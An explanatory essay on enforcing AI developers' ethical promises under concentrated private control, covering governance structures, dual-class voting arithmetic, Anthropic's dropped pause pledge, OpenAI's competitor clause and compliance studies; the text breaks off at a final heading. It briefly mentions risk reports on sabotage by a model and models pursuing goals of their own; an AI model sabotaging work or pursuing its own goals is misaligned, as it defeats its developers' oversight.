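# Can AI ethics be enforced when a few private companies control frontier development?

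## What enforcement means and who owns the developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only a handful of companies do this, and private individuals and institutions, not states, own them. Most have made ethical commitments, which are stated promises to do or not do something for the sake of others, such as holding back a dangerous model or refusing certain uses. Enforcement means that someone other than the company can find out about a breach and impose a remedy or penalty without the company's consent. A chief executive keeping a promise because he believes in it does not count as enforcement, though it may do a lot of good.

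A safety framework is a company's published policy on the risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. Suppose a company has promised not to release a model above that threshold, and its new model is above it. Then a rival releases a model that is just as dangerous, and customers start to leave. The case for keeping the promise now looks weaker, because the company is losing customers by holding back while the danger is already out in the world. Someone has to decide whether the company will still keep its promise.

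OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has put in writing at least part of its process for deciding whether to release a model, which *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards, then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designate decides whether it is safe enough to release. A Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit above the company, can halt the release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. OpenAI accepted this power in an October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, leaves unclear in its prospectus (the document a company gives investors before it sells them shares) who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told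 Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board.

Four questions help with cases like this, whether the would-be enforcer is a committee, a trust, a court or a regulator:

- Who can detect a breach?
- Who decides that it is one?
- Who can compel the company to comply, or punish it?
- Who can remove or overrule that person?

Detection is hard because the company holds the test results. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed", since companies need not publish much. Deciding matters because thresholds leave room for judgment, and a chief executive who rules on his own model has an interest in the answer. When people talk about enforcement, they usually mean compulsion, such as an order to stop, a fine or a dismissal. But an enforcer that can detect, decide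 and compel can still fail if the company's leaders or their backers can remove it.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but when it used that power in 2023, it had to reverse the decision. On 17 November the board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety, so the episode did not test whether the board could enforce a safety promise.

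### How a company is governed

Founders form a company by filing a charter, also called a certificate of incorporation, with a government. The charter sets out the company's purpose, its classes of shares and how shareholders elect the board of directors. Shareholders own the company but vote on only a few matters, mainly board seats, mergers and changes to the charter. The board hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. The chief executive makes the other decisions, which normally include what to release and when. Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty.

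So a shareholder who objects to a release has no direct way to stop it. She can vote for other directors at the next annual meeting, and if enough shareholders join her, those directors can replace the chief executive. Because this takes months and a release can take an afternoon, shareholder votes matter in the case of the dangerous model mostly because they determine who is on the board and who is chief executive when the company decides whether to release it.

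A share class is a category of stock with its own votes and its own claim on the company's profits. When classes carry unequal votes, people with a small part of the stock can control the company. Anyone who can decide shareholder votes alone is a controlling shareholder. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

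Anthropic has five classes of stock. Members of the public can buy Class A shares with one vote each, but all the Class A shares together never have more than 49.9% of the vote. Seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through a company of their own, which pays them nothing but has the remaining 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. The seven own only about a tenth of Anthropic's stock, going by the share counts Lichtenberg gives. Business partners including Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as Class A shares but almost no votes.

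Three other legal forms are common among AI developers. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects and a public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's purpose, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* quotes it, is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...". A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors must serve its stated mission. In a trust, trustees hold property for a purpose or for other people's benefit. The property can include company shares and their votes.

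A nonprofit or a trust can therefore act as a mission guardian, a body outside the ordinary shareholders with power to protect a company's stated purpose. At Anthropic, this is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of its directors. At OpenAI, it is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the directors of the for-profit company. Authority over the board, and through it the chief executive, then comes from the guardian as well as the shareholders, though the guardian's existence doesn't establish how much power it has in practice.

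### Privately owned does not mean unlisted

The word "private" has two meanings here. A company is privately owned if private persons or institutions own it, rather than the state. In finance, "private company" often means one whose shares don't trade on a stock exchange. OpenAI used the phrase in this second sense in June 2026, when it filed confidential papers for a possible share sale. It said that a listing might take a while because there were things it wanted to do "that are likely easier as a private company", according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It now has many more owners, but it is still privately owned in the first sense.

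Listing helps most with detection. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Associated Press that once a company is public, "people are checking your balance sheet" and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US share market regulator, governs it. A listed company must also describe the risks to its business, and Anthropic's filing included a warning about catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. But these disclosures are for investors, who may not learn what a developer's testers recently found from reading its quarterly losses.

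A stock market listing need not give new shareholders the power to remove anyone. Anthropic told prospective buyers of Class A shares that their votes generally could not affect the outcome of a shareholder vote or director election. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

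### Who owns the main developers

The table is current as of December 2026. The fourth column covers shareholder votes and board elections, not who decides on a particular release.

| Developer | Legal form | Listed? | Who can outvote everyone else | Mission guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Yes, since November 2026 | Seven co-founders together on most matters, but a trust elects most directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
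| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | No | The OpenAI Foundation, in choosing directors | OpenAI Foundation |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Alphabet is | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | None |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg | None |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | SpaceX is, since June 2026 | Elon Musk | None |
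| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Ordinary company, incorporated in the Cayman Islands | Yes | No single shareholder, but a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | None |

The voting positions for Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba come from the companies' 2025 filings. Founders can lose such a position by selling or giving away stock.

OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the Foundation's stake as 26% in October 2025, with Microsoft holding roughly 27% and employees and other investors 47%. The Foundation did not have a majority of the stock, and its control rests on special rights to appoint and replace directors. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that follows the restructuring, only the nonprofit's board can hire the company's directors, but others can also fire them. OpenAI has also delayed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO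 to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Eight people can settle an ordinary shareholder vote at four of the five American developers, leaving aside the board seats that Anthropic's trust fills. They are Page and Brin at Alphabet, Zuckerberg at Meta, Musk at SpaceX and four of Anthropic's seven co-founders. Any four co-founders are enough because Anthropic's Class F share votes as a majority of the seven choose, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. The companies also own parts of one another. Google holds stock in Anthropic, its competitor, and Microsoft was OpenAI's largest single shareholder in October 2025, just ahead of the Foundation.

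Money is one reason the field stays this small. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in early 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and SpaceX absorbed xAI that February, for a combined value of $1.25 trillion. SpaceX then raised $75 billion from its listing in June, and Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. A newcomer with a better ethical record would need access to money on a similar scale, so customers or staff are unlikely to be able to discipline the incumbents by going elsewhere. They could still move between the incumbents, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company.

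### Two views of private control

Some people conclude from this concentration that private control makes ethics optional, because those who made the promise also hold the votes and can drop it once it becomes expensive. Wise remarks that Anthropic's public shareholders must take its founders' stewardship on faith because they cannot vote to change it. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders went further in June 2026 and proposed a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies.

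Mission guardians do not fully answer this worry. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee, and Aprill thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position. The Foundation also has a large financial stake in the company's growth. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

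The opposing view is that control by committed people protects ethics from markets and governments. If an ordinary listed company held back its best model while a rival sold one, its shareholders would soon object and could replace the board, but founders with secure votes could continue to hold the model back. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes shielding founders from shareholder pressure as the general purpose of such shares. Anthropic calls its seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock in the company, which should weaken their financial incentives but not remove them. Governments apply pressure too. Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, and Axios suggests that its status as a public benefit corporation arguably became prominent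 then. The company has also long worried about authoritarians gaining control of AI, which state ownership would not obviously prevent.

Sam Altman's decision not to list OpenAI in 2026 looks like a small example of the benefits of staying unlisted. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported that in September 2026 he called it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, gives his reason as work on safety and alignment, that is, on getting models to do what people intend. He may well have meant it, but it is hard to give the example much weight because OpenAI was struggling that autumn to raise money on the terms it wanted. By December it had cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it expected. OpenAI's own leadership could also reverse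 the decision.

The second view has a good point about shareholders. Giving them more votes would make it easier to remove founders who break a promise, but also founders who keep one when it hurts the business, and investors who want growth seem more likely to use their votes for the second purpose. But founders who have control can also change their minds. If the company in the opening case decides to match its rival's release, shareholders won't be able to outvote the founders to prevent it. The promise is enforceable only if somebody else could stop the release, and Frazier describes Anthropic's choice of five trustees for that kind of role as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

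## Find out what was promised, who can change it and whether it was kept

A developer can make the same promise in a blog post, a sales contract or an agreement with an attorney general. How easily it can drop the promise depends mostly on which it chose. The table lists kinds of document from least to most binding.

| Document | Example | Who can change it | Notice | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
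| Published principle | Google's AI Principles | The company's management | None | Criticism |
| Joint pledge to a government | White House commitments of 2023 | The company can't rewrite the text, but can stop following it | None | Criticism |
| Safety framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company, often with board approval | At Anthropic, publication by the day the change takes effect | An internal investigation, and in some US states a possible fine |
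| Charter purpose | Anthropic's public benefit purpose | Directors and shareholders together | A shareholder vote and a filing with the state | A lawsuit by certain shareholders |
| Contract term | Limits on military use in a sales contract | Both parties together | Whatever the contract provides | Damages or termination, if the other party wants them |
| Agreement with a state attorney general | OpenAI's October 2025 memorandum | The company and the attorney general together | The attorney general has to agree first | The attorney general can go to court |
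| Statute | California's SB 53 | The legislature | A public legislative process | Fines |

This order is a judgement, and a particular document can be stronger or weaker than its place in the table. A contract protects an ethical promise only if the other party wants the promise kept, and the people the promise is meant to protect have usually signed nothing. Suppose a developer sells a model to an army on condition that nobody uses it for domestic surveillance. The condition binds the army, but the developer can waive it. (Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about limits of this kind.)

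A charter purpose is hard to change, but it is so broad that it is also hard to break. Willison (2026) found two versions of Anthropic's purpose in its Delaware filings. In 2021 the purpose was to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and in later filings it was "for the long term benefit of humanity". A judge could not tell from either version whether releasing a particular model was a breach. Owners with enough votes can also remove a charter purpose. xAI started as a Nevada benefit corporation and had given up that status by May 2024, but this was not widely known until CNBC reported it in August 2025.

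New laws have moved safety frameworks up the table. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a company that breaks its own rules may be fined. Illinois will require audits, but according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the auditors will check whether a company follows its framework, not whether the framework is good enough. In both states the company still writes the rules, and it can keep its voluntary promises separate from its legal ones. Anthropic, for example, has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, so someone who finds a strong promise in its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy should check whether the compliance framework includes it too.

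Even an agreement with an attorney general can change if the attorney general is willing. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that if OpenAI's structure kept it from getting a good price for its shares, he would not be surprised to see the company ask to modify its agreement.

### Google's weapons pledge

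Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and technologies for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". In February 2025 it deleted the list. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

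Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, announced the change in a blog post. They wrote about global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They did not need consent from anyone outside the company, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin could have outvoted any shareholders who objected.

The new wording also makes a breach harder to identify. If Google had sold a targeting system in 2020, anyone who found out could have pointed to the commitment it had broken. Under the new wording, it would be much harder to show that Google's oversight of such a sale was not "appropriate", because Google decides what is appropriate.

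Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed their bans on military uses, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first framework of its kind from any developer. It consisted of if-then rules. If a model became able to give real help with making biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

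Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company plans to have whatever its rivals do from a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry. The company writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund compared the two versions for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The old policy required strong future safeguards by default, but let Anthropic lower them if its competitors did without. The new policy requires weaker ones by default, and Anthropic will add stronger ones if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. For example, the old policy required more capable models to have security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing them, which the new policy instead recommends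 to the industry. Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic decides whether either situation has arisen, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell. Neither promise would apply in the case of the rival that releases an equally dangerous model.

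The old promise was weaker than many people believed. The first version had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in version 2.0, released in October 2024, widened the exception considerably. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic, admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it was easy to get the impression of a binding commitment to pause even if others did not, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

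#### The reasons for dropping it

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the new version. Its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had been slow to act. Some safeguards for more capable models, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

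The argument behind these is about competition. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones stop while the careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an Anthropic executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

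Karnofsky is unusually frank that keeping the promise could have meant a pause lasting years. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the matching safeguards ready by then without such a pause or restrictions with much the same effect. He didn't think such a pause would be a good idea for Anthropic. He writes that it might have been if it had made the rest of the world take notice, but that people would probably have dismissed it as a false alarm while the evidence of danger was unclear.

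He also thinks that the old rules were distorting the company's judgement. If reaching a threshold triggers a ruinously expensive safeguard, everybody has a reason to conclude that the model has not reached it. One case raises the question of whether this happened. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic stated that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a higher one and turned the obligation into a recommendation. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly beyond its predecessor.

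Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to favor it on balance. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last. They also like the Risk Reports that the new policy requires every three to six months, in which Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. But a pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and admitting to high risk in a report will not have the same effect.

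The argument about competition seems right as far as it goes, since a pause by one company might well achieve little. But it would apply to almost any promise that costs a company business. If it justifies dropping a promise, voluntary promises will last only while they cost companies little business or while rivals make the same ones. Anthropic more or less accepts this, writing in the policy that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

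#### Who could have stopped the change

Under the RSP, the chief executive and an employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Consultation does not give the trust a veto, but the trust elects most of the board. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public is not guaranteed advance warning. The version history in Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. Not all of the changes weakened the policy. In April 2026, for example, the trust gained the power to ask for outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers.

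Anthropic also handles breaches of its policy largely internally. Employees can report them anonymously, the Responsible Scaling Officer normally interprets the policy, and the board gets a quarterly update. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

In October 2024 Anthropic itself reported four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of the policy. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out what a model can do. It judged that none of these failures had posed more than minimal risk. They were small, and few companies would have published them. But Anthropic found the breaches, judged how serious they were and chose the remedies, which included relaxing the missed deadline from three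 months to six.

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that the February change to its policy broke its commitments, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky replies that the company had always been able to revise the policy. He has the stronger argument about the rules, because Anthropic appears to have followed its published procedure. His critics are right about enforcement, because people relied on a promise that the company could withdraw without asking them.

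#### The Center for AI Safety's statement

In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised a public protest. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the signatories accuse the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the Center's three charges: Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself but presents it to investors as a core advantage, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The signatories disagree about most things in AI, and some are safety researchers while others want to build AI as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000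 signatories within a week.

The charge about pausing is accurate, although "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, gives some support to the charge about self-improving AI. Mowshowitz takes self-improvement to be the core of the business plan and concludes that Anthropic will not slow down by itself. The company's general defence is that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". A spokesperson said this in September, after a departing researcher accused the company of gambling with people's lives, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. This could be true and the signatories could still be right, because the industry's strongest safeguards might not be enough.

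The protest had no visible effect on the sale of shares. A protest with a thousand signatures can damage a company's reputation, but it can't force the company to reinstate a promise.

### OpenAI's competitor clause and the word "safely"

OpenAI's first safety framework, of December 2023, allowed it to release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after adding safeguards. In a new version published in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it first confirmed that the danger in the world had changed, publicly admitted the adjustment, checked that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still kept its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

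This almost exactly matches the opening case of the rival's dangerous model. The conditions are sensible, and the public admission would help outsiders detect a change. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, and it didn't need anyone else's consent to adopt the clause, which it did six months after Anthropic had widened its own exception. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments too, and that Meta had retreated from its own. They saw the same weakness at all the developers, none of which has to apply its rules strictly when competitors don't.

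OpenAI's mission statement has also changed. In its tax return for 2023, the nonprofit described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". In the return for 2024, filed after the restructuring in October 2025, the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". The nonprofit writes this description itself. Critics saw the loss of "safely" as a sign of where the company was heading, and they may be right, but the change probably matters little for enforcement. Fried told Gioino that he considered the removal "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the nonprofit to focus on safety and it keeps its veto. The word was also unlikely to decide a lawsuit, and the shorter mission had been in OpenAI's public charter of principles since 2018.

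### How well companies have kept their promises

The most thorough check covers the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023, with Apple joining in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders try to make its models misbehave. Two researchers scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

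The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief would need these to copy the model. Companies averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, and only one of the commitments, on public reporting, required disclosure. A company might also have good reasons to keep its security measures private. Other scores are probably too generous. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound though they made no models that produce them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.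 The study is better evidence of how little outsiders can verify than of which companies kept their word. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, and Wang and colleagues identify the difficulty of verifying them as their main flaw.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a more specific promise to the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. It is easy to check whether a company has published one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and tracks these frameworks, counted 12 by the end of 2025, or about 60% of the signatories, and some of those were late. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but did not finish it until August. Mistral and Z.ai, which both signed in Seoul, still had no framework when the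 Future of Life Institute checked in mid-2026, and their only penalty has been a bad grade.

The Seoul signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Rewriting a company's own framework does not alter this text. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed it, and all have since weakened their own pledges to pause. The Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds, which the companies could cite in their defense and which would make the promise very hard to enforce.

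The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and more subjective. In July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and most of the evidence came from the companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. The index mainly measures whether a company's practices are good, not whether they match its promises, so a company that promised nothing and did nothing would still fail.

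There is at least no sign that the index is biased towards Anthropic, which came first with a C+. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, signed the November statement against Anthropic, as did the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, and one of the seven experts, David Krueger. Signing it is consistent with ranking Anthropic first, because a company with a C+ is still far from safe.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies disclose about their main models. In the 2025 edition, researchers from Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies out of 100. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had also revised the questions. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, OpenAI and the other large developers in the index scored in the middle. If outsiders depend on disclosure to detect a breach, their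 ability to do so seems to have declined.

### Whether the form of ownership explains the scores

Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in the safety index and are the only public benefit corporations (PBCs) among its nine companies. This looks like evidence that the legal form works. The table shows their results alongside those of some other companies.

| Company | Legal form | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Safety index, July 2026 |
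|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For-profit under a nonprofit; a PBC since October 2025 | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | PBC | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | Ordinary corporation | 77% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation | 73% | Not graded |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | 67% | D+ (1.32) |
| Inflection | PBC | 37% | Not graded |
| Apple | Ordinary corporation | 13% | Not graded |
| xAI | Ordinary corporation | Did not sign | F (0.65) |

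If the grades were unrelated to legal form and every ranking of the nine companies were equally likely, Anthropic and OpenAI would take the top two places by chance once in 36 times, because nine companies make 36 possible pairs. With seven companies there are 21 pairs, so it would happen once in 21 times.

The result is fragile, even though it would happen by luck only once in 36 times. OpenAI was only 0.27 points ahead of Google DeepMind, less than the usual step between grades, such as from C to C+. If a few of the experts had graded Google slightly higher, the two PBCs would have come first and third. Two given companies out of nine would both finish in the top three by luck once in 12 times, which is too often to persuade many people.

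The calculation can also rule out only luck, not the many other possible explanations. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the two companies share people and ideas about safety from before either was a PBC, which makes them closer to one observation than two. The experts also assess whether a company's legal structure puts safety before profit, so the grade partly measures the structure itself. However, averaging the other five letter grades without governance gives the same top three in the same order.

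The White House study weakens the case further. It included two PBCs, Anthropic and the chatbot developer Inflection, and Inflection tied for eleventh place out of 16. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, which may explain its score better than its legal form does. OpenAI came first before it was a PBC, although a nonprofit already controlled it. Scores differed much more by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, than by legal form. The Forum's six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies, and four of the six are ordinary listed corporations. This doesn't show that joining the Forum makes a company keep its promises, because its members are also among the largest developers, with the most staff to write and publish documents.

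Following one company through a change of legal form would be more informative. OpenAI is the only large developer that has become a public benefit corporation since the safety index began. It ranked second in July 2025, three months before the conversion, and second again a year later.

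## Count the votes: founder control

A controlling shareholder can choose the board, so anyone judging a company's promise needs to know whether the company has such a shareholder. Company filings list how much stock the founders own, and readers can work out the founders' votes from this with a short calculation.

### From shares to votes

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder owns 100 of them, each with ten votes, and the other 900 shares have one vote each. The founder then has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 52.6%, while owning a tenth of the stock.

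For the general case, let e be the fraction of the stock that the founder owns and k the number of votes on each of the founder's shares. If the whole company counts as 1, the founder has ke votes and everyone else has 1 − e, so:

founder's share of the votes = ke / (ke + 1 − e)

The founder has a majority when ke is larger than 1 − e, or equivalently when e is larger than 1/(k + 1). With ten votes per share, the founder needs just over 1/11 of the stock, or about 9.1%. With twenty votes per share, 4.8% is enough.

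The formula assumes that all the founder's shares carry extra votes, that nobody else has such shares and that every share has at least one vote. If any of these assumptions is false, it is safer to multiply each person's shares by the votes each share carries, then divide by the total number of votes.

### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg held 342 million of Meta's 2.54 billion shares, or 13.5%, on 1 April 2026, according to the company's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sends to shareholders before their annual vote. Nearly all of his were Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. The formula gives him 60.9% of the votes, and Meta reports 60.8%. He could sell almost a third of his shares and keep his majority, as long as the shares he sold became one-vote shares.

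Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a third class of stock with no votes. These Class C shares make up 45% of its stock, so only the other 55% counts in a vote. For a majority of the votes, a founder with ten-vote shares needs just over 1/11 of that 55%, or about 5% of the whole company. Alphabet also pays its employees in Class C shares, so it can keep issuing stock without diluting anyone's votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, gives Larry Page 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3% on 6 April 2026. Investors who want equal votes put the two founders' combined ownership at less than 11%, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*.

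Neither Page nor Brin alone has a majority of the votes, a limited check that Meta and SpaceX lack. If the two disagreed about a promise, Brin could outvote Page with the support of about 60% of the Class A votes, which belong mostly to outside investors.

Of the three companies, SpaceX, which owns xAI, gives its founder the most control. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a June 2026 version of its prospectus, shows Elon Musk with about 82% of the votes after the listing. He holds about 46% of the stock, or about 40% without the 1.3 billion Class B shares that he keeps only if SpaceX meets certain targets. He can already vote those shares, which carry about a fifth of the company's votes.

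| Company | Founder | Date | Share of stock | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 1 April 2026 | 13.5% | 60.8% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 6 April 2026 | Less than 11%, according to investors who want equal votes | 52.7% |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | On listing, June 2026 | 46%, or 40% without unearned shares | 82% |

(Anthropic's founder share needs no such arithmetic, because its 50.1% of the vote doesn't depend on how much stock the founders own.)

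Voting percentages also may not reflect special rights in the charter. At SpaceX, the Class B shareholders elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share exists, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. He owns more than 90% of the Class B shares. A group of fund overseers pointed out in a letter reported by Fortune (2026) that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose his job only if he votes against himself.

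Buying other companies with stock barely weakens this control, because SpaceX pays in shares that carry one vote each. The Motley Fool's *A New SEC Filing Reveals Exactly How Many Shares of SpaceX* (2026) calculates that the $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reduced Musk's share of the vote by less than one percentage point. Even a merger with Tesla could leave him with 56% of the vote, according to Mullick's *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk* (2026).

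### What outside shareholders have tried

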